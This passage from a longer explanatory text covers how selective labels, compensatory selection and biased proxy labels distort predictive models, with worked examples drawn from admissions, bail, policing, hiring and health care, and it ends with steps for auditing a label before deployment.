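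*Predictive validities* (2009) objects to correcting correlations in this way at all. It notes that corrections had raised some correlations for the GRE, an American test for graduate admission, from .24 to .38 and from .25 to .50. It argues that a test which predicts poorly among students will probably predict poorly among applicants too. A corrected figure is indeed an extrapolation, but a college uses a test to choose among applicants, so the correlation among applicants is the one that matters in deciding whether the test is worth using. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recounts that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge a selection exam by how well it ranks the people who passed.

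### Strengths that seem to trade off

Most selective colleges weigh several criteria at once, which can distort the data on admitted students even when their scores span the full range. For example, a college might have 400 applicants, half with a high test score and half with excellent references, with no relation between the two. If it admits the 300 who have at least one of these strengths, every admitted student with a low score has excellent references, but only half of those with a high score do. High scores and excellent references are therefore negatively correlated among admitted students.

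Now suppose someone with neither strength has a 20 percent chance of graduating, and excellent references add 40 percentage points. The table compares a useful test with a useless one.

| Graduation rate | A high score adds 20 points | A high score adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants, high score | 60% | 40% |
| All applicants, low score | 40% | 40% |
| Admitted students, high score | 60% | 40% |
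| Admitted students, low score | 60% | 60% |

Among admitted students, the useful test appears to have no value, while higher scores on the useless test appear to predict less success. *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* (Huber, Cohen and Staub, 2022) found the same pattern in simulations with ten million applicants. Rejecting as few as 5 percent of them could make a useless test correlate negatively with success. The paper also found no significant correlation between height and contribution to winning among 540 NBA players, whose heights ranged from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3. Height matters in basketball, but short players reach the NBA only if they are exceptional at something else.

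Huber and colleagues conclude that the lack of a correlation is evidence in favour of a test. This holds if the college gave the test real weight and the other criteria also predict success. If the college had ignored scores and admitted everyone with excellent references, the useful test would show its full 20-point advantage (80 percent against 60), and the lack of a correlation would be evidence against it.

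Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, reached a similar view after critics of the physics GRE pointed to successful astronomers with low scores. He simulated admissions where performance depended on two independent strengths and graduate schools took the top 23 percent. Among admitted students, each strength's correlation with performance depended as much on how the schools had weighed the two strengths as on how much each one contributed to performance. Giving one strength the wrong weight could make its correlation negative.

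A predictive model can avoid this problem if the college recorded both strengths. In the example, students with both graduate 80 percent of the time, those with only references 60 percent and those with only a high score 40 percent, so a model that has both features will weight each correctly. The formula for selection on a total was made for cases where the college has kept the total score it selected on, so Huber and colleagues seem too pessimistic about those cases when they say they know of no technique that corrects for compensatory selection. Neither remedy is available if an admissions officer was impressed by an applicant and never recorded why.

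### Lenient and strict judges

American bail judges decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial, and nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. The judges also see defendants in person and form impressions that the court file leaves out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that a judge often sets an amount the defendant must pay to be released, so someone may be in jail because they couldn't pay rather than because they were a high risk.

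*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges do. It uses New York City cases and takes failure to appear in court as the main outcome, because that was the risk judges had to consider under New York law. The algorithm's decisions cannot be compared directly with the judges' decisions, because there is no outcome to check when the algorithm would release someone whom the judge jailed.

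They got around this by using the fact that defendants are assigned to judges almost at random, and some judges are much more lenient than others. In a hypothetical example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail to appear. A strict judge with a similar 100 releases 80, and 14 fail to appear. The researcher uses the algorithm to choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, those with the highest predicted risk. The outcomes of all ten are known because the lenient judge released them, so the comparison requires no guesses about jailed defendants. If seven of the ten failed to appear, the algorithm's 80 releases would have led to 11 failures, three fewer than the strict judge's 80.

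The best-known estimate comes from a policy simulation in which ranking defendants by predicted risk cut crime (the study's shorthand for its outcome) by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. The simulation releases some defendants whom judges had jailed, so it estimates their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. If judges jailed them because of something alarming in the courtroom, the simulation underestimates their risk. The comparison of lenient and strict judges doesn't assume that jailed and released defendants with similar records are equally risky, but it can only test jailing more people than a lenient judge did, not releasing people whom every judge would have jailed.

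Judges may also care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, such as violence or racial fairness. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several of these and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime as well as racial disparities. This is good evidence that judges misjudge risk, but weaker evidence about what happens when a court adopts an algorithm, because judges can overrule it. Later studies of algorithms working alongside human decision-makers have found mixed effects on accuracy and racial disparities.

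### When prejudice improves a group's record

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved that a model trained on data from selectors who are prejudiced against a group can favor that group. Consider 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, with identical recorded features. The manager learns each applicant's chance of doing the job well from an unrecorded interview. The chances are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent, with 20 people from each group at each level. The manager hires anyone from A with a chance of at least 50 percent, but requires a higher chance for applicants from B.

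| Manager's bar for group B | Hired from B | Success rate of B's hires | B's applicants who were hired and succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (same as for A) | 60 | 70% | 42% |
| 70% | 40 | 80% | 32% |
| 90% | 20 | 90% | 18% |

A model trained on the performance of past hires predicts a 70 percent chance of success for applicants from A. For applicants from B, it predicts 80 percent if the bar for B was 70, and 90 percent if the bar was 90. All these predictions are too high, since the true average is 50 percent in both groups. The overestimate for B grows with the manager's prejudice against B, so the error favours B. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

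The direction of the bias depends on the choice of label. A model that predicts who was hired gives B's applicants a 60, 40 or 20 percent chance as the bar rises, so it reproduces the prejudice. As the last column shows, so does a model that counts everyone the manager rejected as a failure. Developers label data in this second way whenever they treat a missing diagnosis as proof of health.

Reversal requires that the label exist only for people selected, that the selectors hold the group to a different standard, and that they use relevant information the model lacks. The label must also be fair. If the manager who set a bar of 70 for B also rates a quarter of B's successful hires as failures, the recorded success rate for B's hires drops from 80 to 60 percent, below A's 70. In hiring, the same person often selects and rates employees, so reversal may be less common there than the theorem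 suggests. If the model has no feature that reveals group membership, the effect can be in either direction.

The same logic applies to police searches. Officers prejudiced against a group search its members on weaker suspicion and find contraband less often, so a model trained on the results of those searches rates the group as less risky. Rambachan and Roth simulated this using New York stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013. They discarded some searches to imitate different degrees of prejudice against Black pedestrians, and hid the officers' stated reasons from the model. As the simulated prejudice increased, the model placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half. Because the prejudice was artificial, the result shows that the mechanism works on realistic data, but not that it dominates in real police records.

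Reversal can also harm a disadvantaged group. If a college lowers its admission standard for that group, it will admit more people with weaker unrecorded qualities, and a model trained on the grades of admitted students may then underrate later applicants from the group.

### Estimating the missing outcomes

Data from lenient judges can help build an algorithm as well as test one. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) uses New York bail cases from 2008 to 2013, in which judges released 72 percent of defendants and 30 percent of those released missed court or were arrested again. If a judge released everyone, that judge's cases would show the misconduct rate for all defendants. No judge does, but some release 85 percent or more, and extending the trend across judges gives an estimate of the rate at full release. For example, if misconduct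 among released defendants were 26 percent for judges who release 70 percent of people, 28 percent for those who release 80 percent and 30 percent for those who release 90 percent, a straight line would reach 32 percent at full release.

The researchers used this method to estimate how misconduct relates to race and to each feature among all defendants, then fitted a linear model to those estimates. Correcting for selection reduced the model's average squared error by about 12.5 percent compared with a conventional model trained on released defendants, but it hardly changed the racial disparity. Among defendants with the same misconduct potential, the conventional model's scores were 2.5 percentage points higher for Black people than for White people. To remove that gap, Arnold and colleagues subtracted from each feature the average racial difference between people with the same misconduct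 potential. The final model was still 12.1 percent more accurate than the conventional one.

These gains and the accuracy figures both depend on the line continuing straight beyond the most lenient judges. The adjustment uses race explicitly, which may be unlawful in the United States. It also treats recorded misconduct, including arrests, as actual misconduct, though the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates.

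Other recent papers show how heavily such methods depend on assumptions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) also uses differences between decision-makers, and describes the conditions for an exact estimate of a model's error as overly strong. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a range of possible answers when decision-makers had private information, and a single answer only if they did not and everyone had some chance of selection. Without any assumptions, the range can be very wide. If a college admits 200 of 500 applicants and 160 of them graduate, the graduation rate for all 500 could be anywhere from 32 percent, if none of the rejected applicants would have graduated, to 92 percent, if all of them would have.

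### Selecting some people at random

An organisation can also collect the missing data deliberately. Arnold and colleagues describe the ideal way to do this as an experiment that randomly assigns some people to a treatment that reveals their outcome. For example, a college could hold a lottery for 50 places among applicants it would otherwise reject. Which of them got in would not depend on anyone's private impressions. The applicants who lost would provide a comparison group, so the college could also learn how much attending it raises earnings. The erratic screeners in Cowgill's hiring study produced a little data of this kind by accident.

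Lotteries have drawbacks, and much of the harm falls on the people involved. If 60 percent of the lottery students graduate, compared with 80 percent of those they displaced, the college will have about ten fewer graduates, and the students who drop out may leave with debts. Fifty students are also too few for a precise estimate. Chance alone would typically move their graduation rate by about 7 points in either direction, and reducing that to 2.5 points would take nearly 400 students. The college would also have to repeat the lottery as its applicants changed.

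Interviewing applicants at random costs an employer much less than hiring them at random. But an interview only records the interviewer's opinion, so the employer would learn which of the people it used to screen out impress its interviewers, but not how well those people would work.

A court can hardly release dangerous defendants at random, but it could randomise borderline cases, where the judge has little reason to prefer either decision and a mistake would do the least harm. A lender could do the same with applicants just below its cut-off. This would show whether the cut-off should move slightly, but the lender would still have no outcomes for applicants far below it.

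## How features carry label bias into predictions

Adding a feature can make a model better at predicting its label but worse at predicting the intended outcome. This can happen when the label contains a systematic error that the feature helps predict. The common advice to include every available feature is right when the label is sound, because a training algorithm will use the features that help and ignore those that don't. Kleinberg and colleagues' case for using race in college admissions is one version of this advice.

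### When leaving out a feature helps

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares two models trained on the same faulty label. The simple model uses some features X, and the complex model uses X and one more feature, Z. Both models have learned the exact average label for each combination of their features, so the complex model can't perform worse because of overfitting, the usual reason for leaving features out.

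The simple model predicts the intended outcome more accurately than the complex one if, among people with the same X, Z rises with the label but falls with the intended outcome, or the reverse. It also does so if, among these people, Z is related to the label but not to the intended outcome. Their result applies when the complex model's prediction is linear in Z.

Opposite signs are enough to justify dropping a feature, but they aren't necessary. For a linear model, the theorem implies that adding Z changes the mean squared error on the intended outcome by

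w × [cov(Y, Z | X) − 2 cov(Y*, Z | X)]

Here w is the weight the model gives to Z, and each covariance is the average among people with the same X. If w is positive, including Z does harm unless its covariance with the intended outcome is more than half its covariance with the label. The 2 appears because including a feature at up to twice its proper weight is still better than leaving it out.

If the label differs from the intended outcome only by random noise unrelated to the features, the two covariances are equal and adding Z reduces the error. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this in an appendix to their 2023 preprint. The advice to keep every feature is correct for labels with only this kind of noise, but it can fail when the error in the label varies with the feature.

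### An example with arrests

To illustrate the condition, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues imagine that a person's arrests depend on their behaviour and on how heavily police patrol their neighbourhood. The label is future arrests, the intended outcome is future behaviour, and the features are past arrests and neighbourhood policing. Every quantity has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Behaviour and policing each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4, and past and future behaviour have a correlation of 0.4.

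Suppose that the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour. Policing then has a covariance of 0.4 with both past and future arrests. Past arrests have a covariance of 0.224 with future arrests and 0.16 with future behaviour. Among people with the same past arrests, the covariance of policing with each outcome is

future arrests: 0.4 − 0.224 × 0.4 = +0.310

future behaviour: 0 − 0.16 × 0.4 = −0.064

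The signs are opposite, so the model should not use the neighbourhood. The negative sign arises even when the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, because it takes fewer offences to build up an arrest record where there are more police. Of two people with the same record, the one from the lightly policed neighbourhood has probably committed more crimes, and will probably commit more in future.

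| | Past arrests only | Past arrests and neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of prediction with future arrests | .22 | .41 |
| Correlation of prediction with future behaviour | .16 | .03 |
| Mean squared error for future arrests | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mean squared error for future behaviour | 0.98 | 1.14 |

Adding the neighbourhood nearly doubles the prediction's correlation with arrests but makes the prediction almost useless for behaviour. The complex model predicts behaviour less accurately than guessing the average for everyone, which would give an error of 1.00.

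Two people each have past arrests one standard deviation above average. Policing in the first person's neighbourhood is one standard deviation above average, and in the second's it is one below. The complex model predicts future arrests of 0.45 for the first person and −0.29 for the second. These are correct as predictions of arrests, but the two people's expected future behaviour is 0.11 and 0.27, respectively. A judge who reads the predictions as a measure of danger will be harsher on the first person, who is the less dangerous of the two.

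If living in a heavily policed neighbourhood is associated with more crime and the other values are unchanged, leaving out the neighbourhood still helps as long as its effect on behaviour is below about 0.38. That is almost as strong as the direct effect of policing on arrests.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then used records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county. Both models predicted rearrest from age and number of past arrests, and the complex model also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knows which of these people went on to commit crimes, so the researchers simulated offending under a range of assumptions. Under their formula, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43 percent chance of offending if the current arrest took place outside the heavily policed areas. If it took place inside them, the chance is 31 percent under one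 assumption and 55 percent under another.

The simple model predicted the simulated crimes better when people from heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record, while the complex model did better when they were sufficiently more likely to offend. Arrest data can't show which assumption is true, so the choice of features depends on a belief about crime that can't be checked by testing the models' accuracy on arrests.

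In health care, chronic conditions measure the intended outcome better than cost does. The researchers studied the same care-management program as Obermeyer's team, using a synthetic copy of the data released to protect patients' privacy. They trained a complex model with 150 features and a simple model with 128 to predict cost. The simple model left out past costs and demographic details such as race. However many places the program had, the simple model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year. It also selected more Black patients. A hospital that has only a cost label might therefore improve its selection by leaving past costs out of the model's features, because past costs also reflect who gets care.

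### Features that reveal a person's group

A model can reproduce a bias against a group only as far as its features reveal who belongs to the group. Ceccon and colleagues measured how well the features reveal this by training a second model to predict each person's group from them. They scored the second model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, where 50 percent is guesswork and 100 percent is perfect. How well the features revealed group membership largely explains why changing favourable labels to unfavourable ones did a lot of damage on some of their datasets and little on others.

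| Dataset and groups | AUC for guessing the group | Gap in true positive rate, original labels | Gap with all of the group's favourable labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (chest X-rays, by gender) | 99.8% | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Adult (income, by gender) | 93% | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| COMPAS (reoffending, by race) | 69% | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (employment, by ethnicity) | 68% | 0.05 | 0.09 |

As the team removed the features that most revealed group membership from the Adult data one at a time, the changed labels had less and less effect on the gap between groups. False labels can still do harm when the gap is small, because a model that can't tell the groups apart spreads the error across both. On Folktables and COMPAS, the true positive rate fell in both groups.

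### Biased scores in a master's program

Isley and colleagues turned this idea into a formula and tested it in their experiment with altered admissions scores for a master's program. The program scores applicants from 4 to 20, and most get between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as the truth, then added an average of b points to men's scores and subtracted an average of b points from women's, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5. The models took text embeddings of each application as input, without gender as a separate feature.

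A well-trained model predicts the average altered score among applicants whose files look alike to it. If a file has a probability p of being a man's, the average alteration among such files is

p × b − (1 − p) × b = (2p − 1) × b

The term E[B | X] is the average label error among people with the same features. The model adds nearly b to the score when the features clearly indicate a man, subtracts nearly b when they clearly indicate a woman, and leaves the score unchanged when they don't indicate either.

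The researchers measured a model's bias with a swap test, the average difference between its predictions for the male and female versions of the same application. Their formula splits the result into two parts:

bias of the trained model = bias of a model trained on the true scores + 2b × (average p for male versions − average p for female versions)

The difference in brackets was 0.91, so with b = 1 the altered labels contributed about 1.8 points in men's favour. The model trained on the true scores favoured women by about two-thirds of a point, though that estimate is imprecise. Together, these give a bias of about 1.2 points in men's favour. As b increased, the measured bias matched the formula almost perfectly.

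A biased model can therefore pass the swap test. If b were about 0.35, the two parts would cancel and the test would detect no bias, even though every woman's label would be too low, by about a third of a point on average.

The size of the effect also depends on the embedding. With a second, open-source embedding model, the difference in brackets was 0.67 instead of 0.91, so b = 1 would contribute about 1.3 points. Yet the AUC for guessing gender fell only from 99.6 to 98.2 percent. A high AUC indicates that a model can pick up the bias, but not how much the cues in a swap test will move its predictions.

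To estimate the effect on admissions, Isley and colleagues admitted the 20 percent of applicants with the highest predicted scores. As b increased, the share of women fell steeply, to almost zero at b = 2.5. The average true score of those admitted also fell, because less-qualified men replaced well-qualified women.

### A missing feature can look like a biased label

Even the model trained on the true scores favoured women. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed something that matters for admission and is more common among women, so the model used gender as a substitute for it.

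Suppose public service is worth 2 points to an applicant, and 60 percent of women and 30 percent of men have done some. If the features don't record public service but do reveal gender, the best available prediction adds 1.2 points for a woman and 0.6 for a man. The swap test will show a bias of 0.6 points in women's favour, even though every label is correct. Reviewers who gave women an extra 0.6 points would produce the same result.

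The predictions are right on average for each gender but wrong for individuals. A woman who has done no public service gets 1.2 points too many, and a man who has done some gets 1.4 too few. Recording public service would fix both errors and remove the bias, but it would not remove a bias caused by the reviewers, so adding a feature is one way to distinguish the two explanations. In the master's program, models that also had detailed academic and professional information showed almost no bias when trained on the true scores, which suggests that a missing feature caused the bias.

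The same mechanism could explain why Amazon's recruiting tool penalized the word "women's", if the tool lacked a job-relevant feature that was more common among men. A missing feature is a reason to give the model more information, while a biased label may be a reason to give it less.

### Removing signs of gender

Redaction replaces names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender with neutral terms before the model reads a file. This makes the male and female versions of an application identical, so the swap test will always show no bias. But men's and women's files also differ in subtler ways, and Isley and colleagues could still guess gender from redacted files with an AUC of about 81 percent. Under the formula above, a redacted file that looks 70 percent likely to be a man's gains 0.4b, and one that looks 30 percent likely loses 0.4b, so the two files are 1.6 points apart when b =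 2.

Older studies had found similar traces of gender and race in job applications. *Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (2022) reports an AUC of 94 percent for predicting gender from 900,000 anonymised résumés. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), researchers removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from real application materials and could still predict race and gender quite accurately. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) describes an experiment in which hiding gender completely made the screening model useless.

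Orthogonalization goes further and removes everything in the features that predicts gender, including subtle differences in wording. If it succeeds, the share of women among those admitted will match their share of applicants, regardless of qualifications. Suppose half of 1,000 applicants for 200 places are women, but women make up 120 of the best 200. A model with no information about gender will admit about 100 women, so about 20 women will lose their places to weaker men. Isley and colleagues add that American courts might treat this as illegal balancing. They rejected the method for these reasons without testing it.

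In a related method, adversarial training, one part of a neural network learns to predict gender while the rest is trained to make that prediction fail. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) compared this method with redaction on 24,000 invented job applicants. They trained models on scores biased by gender, then counted how many of the 100 applicants with the best unbiased scores appeared in each model's top 100. The table shows the results for MPNet, one of the nine embedding models they tried.

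| Treatment of the applicants' biographies | Best men found | Best women found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 37% |
| Adversarial training | 90% | 65% |
| Redaction | 82% | 67% |
| Both | 88% | 75% |

Redaction and adversarial training both helped, and redaction was generally more effective. Combining them was less reliable than the table suggests. With another embedding model, RoBERTa, adding adversarial training to redacted text widened the gap between men and women from 13 to 25 points. After redaction, the researchers could still correctly guess the gender of 75 to 80 percent of applicants.

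Marginalization keeps the full text but averages the model's predictions for the male and female versions of each application. This guarantees zero bias on the swap test, whatever caused the original difference. In the master's program, part of that difference arose because the model used gender in place of a missing feature. Averaging the predictions without supplying that feature penalized women, though there was no evidence in the true scores that women had been overrated. Marginalization generally did better than redaction, but it still produced a class with substantially fewer women and much weaker academic preparation than a model built on a rubric did.

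### Choosing features with a rubric

When a rubric is used, experts list what should count, and the model gets only those items and any permitted structured data. Isley and colleagues worked with admissions officers to define 396 items. Fourteen rate the essays, 8 summarise work history, 39 describe the recommendation letters and 335 cover academic records, down to grades in particular courses. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored every application on each item.

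| Model's input | Women among those admitted | True scores of those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Almost none at b = 2.5 | Fall as b increases |
| Redacted text | Fewer than with the rubric | Lower than with the rubric |
| Rubric items | Share stays stable | Highest of the methods tested |

The rubric model showed almost no bias on the swap test at any value of b. As in the arrest example, the full-text model predicted the altered scores better, but the rubric model predicted the true scores better. Once a model has the rubric items, the rest of the text mostly helps it predict the bias the researchers added.

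This comparison favours the rubric, because the researchers drew its items from the guide that admissions officers used to produce the "true" scores. A fairer test used the first-year grades of students who enrolled in 2024, in quantitative courses, as the true scores. The rubric model again selected students with higher grades than the full-text model did, and the share of women changed much less as the researchers biased the grades. But the program had admitted all of these students, so the test provides little evidence about rejected applicants.

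A rubric's quality also depends on its coverage. Models given a random tenth of the features still showed almost no bias on the swap test, but they admitted weaker classes. Writing a good rubric takes a lot of expert time, and the language model that applies it can make mistakes. Some items received detectably different scores for the male and female versions of an application, though most differences were close to zero. A rubric that leaves out group membership also loses that information where it would help, which may be the case when one group of patients has less complete family histories.

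All of this evidence comes from one program, and the researchers simulated the bias by shifting scores according to gender alone. Real reviewers may instead undervalue particular courses, jobs or kinds of experience. A rubric offers less protection against this kind of bias, because it may include the undervalued item, and the model will then learn to give that item the wrong weight.

Isley and colleagues tested this by raising the scores of applicants who had majored in business, economics or engineering, where men were overrepresented, and lowering everyone else's. The rubric model still admitted more women than the full-text model. But as the researchers increased the advantage for those majors, the true scores of the applicants the rubric model admitted fell, eventually below those of the applicants the full-text model admitted. The swap test showed almost no bias however large the advantage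 was, since changing an applicant's name and pronouns doesn't change their major.

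## Checking a proxy before deployment

Isley and colleagues' swap test showed almost no bias when the altered labels favoured certain majors, and a test on held-out data would have favoured the model that copied the alteration most closely. Neither test compares the label with anything better. To do that, an organisation can work through five steps before it uses a model:

1. State the intended outcome in words.
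2. Trace how people and systems produce the label.
3. List other labels that could replace it.
4. Compare the label with better evidence, separately for each group.
5. Keep the label, replace it or abandon the prediction.

Teams benefit from stating the goal in words before they build a model, because once they have an accurate one, they are tempted to define the goal as whatever it predicts.

### Stating the outcome and tracing the label

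People who use a model often don't know what it predicts. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health-care organisations, gives the example of a manager who calls a model a "risk engine". When asked which variable it predicts, the manager says that it predicts risk. Only the developer's promotional material shows that the variable is next year's medical spending.

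*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) suggests finding the intended outcome by imagining an oracle who can answer any question about the future. Its main example is a child-welfare hotline, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The agency would ask the oracle whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year if nobody investigates.

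The agency cannot answer that question from any record. It could use another call to the hotline within six months as its label, but people sometimes call about children who are safe, and nobody may call about a child who is being neglected. People also report poor families and families of colour more often than other families at the same level of risk. The agency could instead use removal of the child from home within two years, which is a more serious event, but it sees removals only among families it investigates.

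A university might want to know whether an applicant, if admitted, would finish a degree within six years and learn what the course teaches. GPA partly measures that learning, but it doesn't measure whether the student finishes in that time.

Tracing the label means finding out who records it, what has to happen before it is recorded and what a missing value means. A clinic that predicts missed appointments may want to know who will choose not to come, but its records also count patients who had no way of getting there. In another case from the playbook, a health organisation wanted to find patients with high blood sugar. It trained its model only on patients who had had a blood test, because training on everyone would have counted untested patients as healthy. It then planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients with the highest predicted risk. The results would also help check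 whether the model works for untested patients.

### How practitioners choose a label

For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they choose what to predict. The data scientists generally started with the data they had and adjusted the label until it seemed good enough, whereas textbooks on measurement recommend defining a construct, designing a measure and then collecting data. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with the materials at hand.

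They wanted a label to be valid, simple, predictable, usable in other settings and affordable. When a label failed one of these criteria, they might replace it or combine several outcomes into one. Some abandoned a project when nothing worked. Guerdan and colleagues also cite Passi and Barocas's 18-month study of a corporate data science team, which repeatedly redefined its task as it learned which data were available and which outcomes it could predict.

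A label that is easier to predict can be a less valid measure of the intended outcome. For example, next year's medical spending may be easier to predict than next year's health, so a team that replaces health with spending could report a more accurate model that is worse at finding sick people. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how often this happens, but they suggest that a team should write down the intended outcome before it first changes the label, and record why it dropped each label it tried.

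Guerdan and colleagues object that most advice on measurement assumes an orderly process and tailor-made data, which data scientists rarely have. The same objection applies to the five steps if a team expects to complete them only once. A team that changes its label halfway through a project should go back to the second step.

### Seven kinds of validity, applied to GPA

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven kinds and treat each as a matter of degree. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide for users of the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, turns these kinds into short questions that a team can answer in any order.

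Face validity means that the values look plausible. GPA mostly has it, since one would expect students who master their courses to get higher grades than students who stop attending. Coston and colleagues call face validity a very weak requirement. It is necessary for a measure to be valid, but not sufficient.

Content validity means that the measure captures the whole construct and nothing else. It has three parts:

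- People may disagree about what the construct means. A dean, an employer and a student could all define success differently, so the university has to say which definition it is using.
- The measure should have the right ingredients. GPA leaves out whether the student graduated, and includes the leniency of their instructors.
- The measure should combine its ingredients properly. GPA gives first-year and final-year grades the same weight, so a student who recovers from a bad start can end up level with one who is getting steadily worse.

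Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct that are already known to be sound. Harvard's percentile ranking had a correlation of about 0.94 with GPA, but both come from the same grades, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is valid. A common exam marked by outsiders would be a better comparison for GPA. Jacobs and Wallach warn of a similar problem with COMPAS, whose scores would probably agree with those of other tools that use arrests as a stand-in for crime.

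Discriminant validity means that the measure doesn't pick up other constructs. To test GPA, a university could check whether, among students with the same mark on a common exam, those with lenient instructors have higher GPAs. A valid measure can still correlate with another construct if the two constructs are related. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a measure of socioeconomic status in the United States should be related to race, and would be suspect if it weren't. Similarly, if students who work long hours to pay their fees learn less, an accurate measure of learning will be related to family income.

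A measure has predictive validity if it predicts related outcomes that played no part in computing it. Accuracy on held-out data doesn't establish this, because it only tests how well a model predicts its label. GPA was only weakly related to Harvard graduates' first jobs, though this may be because their grades varied little. Coston and colleagues describe a stronger result for a model used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that predicts whether a child will be removed from home. Children with high scores were more likely to go to hospital with an injury. Hospital records don't depend on the child-welfare agency's decisions, so this is good evidence that the model detects danger to children, although some families are quicker than others to seek treatment.

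A measure has hypothesis validity if it behaves as expected from what is already known about the construct. If grades measure learning, teaching that lowers learning should lower grades. In Denning and colleagues' study of high schools, lenient teachers gave higher grades but their students learned slightly less. This counts against using grades to compare students who had different teachers.

Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. Jacobs and Wallach report that some schools manipulated their scores after districts began to judge teachers by their students' test results, and that teachers taught to the test. Bad consequences are a reason not to use a measure, and with GPA they also change what it measures. The more a university rewards GPA, the more students will choose leniently graded courses, and the more GPA will reflect lenient grading.

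On this evidence, GPA is a reasonable label for comparing students who took similar courses in the same years, but a poor one for comparing engineering students with history students.

### Comparing the label with better evidence

The playbook sets out four steps for an organisation that may already have dozens of models in use:

1. List every algorithm, including simple scoring rules, and make a senior person responsible for the list.
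2. Screen each one for bias.
3. Retrain the biased ones or stop using them.
4. Set up a permanent team, with written records, a safe way for staff to report concerns and regular repeat audits.

Obermeyer and colleagues consider an algorithm biased if people with the same score have different needs depending on their group. To screen for this, an organisation writes down what each algorithm should predict and what it actually predicts, and notes how the difference might affect disadvantaged groups. For the most worrying cases, it then plots the algorithm's score on the horizontal axis and the average of a better measure of need on the vertical axis, with a separate line for each group. If the lines are apart, people with the same score have different needs. In the health-cost case, the lines for Black and White patients nearly coincided when the vertical axis showed cost, but separated when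 it showed chronic conditions.

Often no single better measure exists, so the playbook recommends comparing the score with several imperfect ones. These should have different faults, because measures that share a fault can agree even when they are wrong. For example, a diagnosis and a blood pressure reading both require the patient to visit a clinic, but only the diagnosis depends on a doctor's judgment.

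The choice of comparison also depends on the decision. One hospital was concerned about its triage rule, which determines how soon emergency patients get a first assessment. The rule combines a nurse's judgment of urgency with an estimate of how many resources the patient will use. Emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and the researchers identified those conditions from diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes. The rule was much better at catching them in White patients than in Black patients. The researchers concentrated on the miss rate because a missed emergency can be fatal, while an unnecessary first assessment does little harm. In a program with few places, selecting someone who doesn't need the program does more harm because it takes a place from someone who does.

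Two pieces of the playbook's advice go too far. Obermeyer and colleagues write that retrained algorithms work better "for everyone", but when places are limited, some patients who would have qualified under the old label no longer do. They also advise focusing more on the label than on the features. That is sensible if a better label is available, but otherwise leaving out a feature may be the best remedy, as in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' example of arrests and neighbourhood policing.

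### Building a gold-standard sample

When existing records contain nothing better than the label, an organisation can carefully measure the intended outcome for a small number of people, known as a gold-standard sample. For example, a university might have outside examiners assess the final projects of several hundred graduates.

The sample has to include people whom the label marks as negative. Suppose a university has 10,000 graduates and its label marks 3,000 as successes. Examiners assess 300 of those 3,000 graduates and 300 of the other 7,000.

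| | Labelled a success | Not labelled a success |
|---|---|---|
| All graduates | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Assessed by examiners | 300 | 300 |
| Successes the examiners found | 270 | 60 |
| Estimated successes among all graduates | 2,700 | 1,400 |

The label misses an estimated 1,400 of 4,100 successes, or 34 percent. The examiners would not have found this if they had looked only at labelled graduates, for whom the label was 90 percent correct. The calculation has to scale each column up to its true size because the sample underrepresents graduates without the label. Dividing the 60 missed successes by the 330 successes the examiners found would give a miss rate of only 18 percent. The university should repeat the check for each group it wants to compare.

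An auditor can also sample most heavily where errors seem likely, as long as the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling in the same way. Ao and colleagues found in simulations that concentrating human checks where a language model's scores were least reliable cut total costs by about half, compared with spreading the checks evenly.

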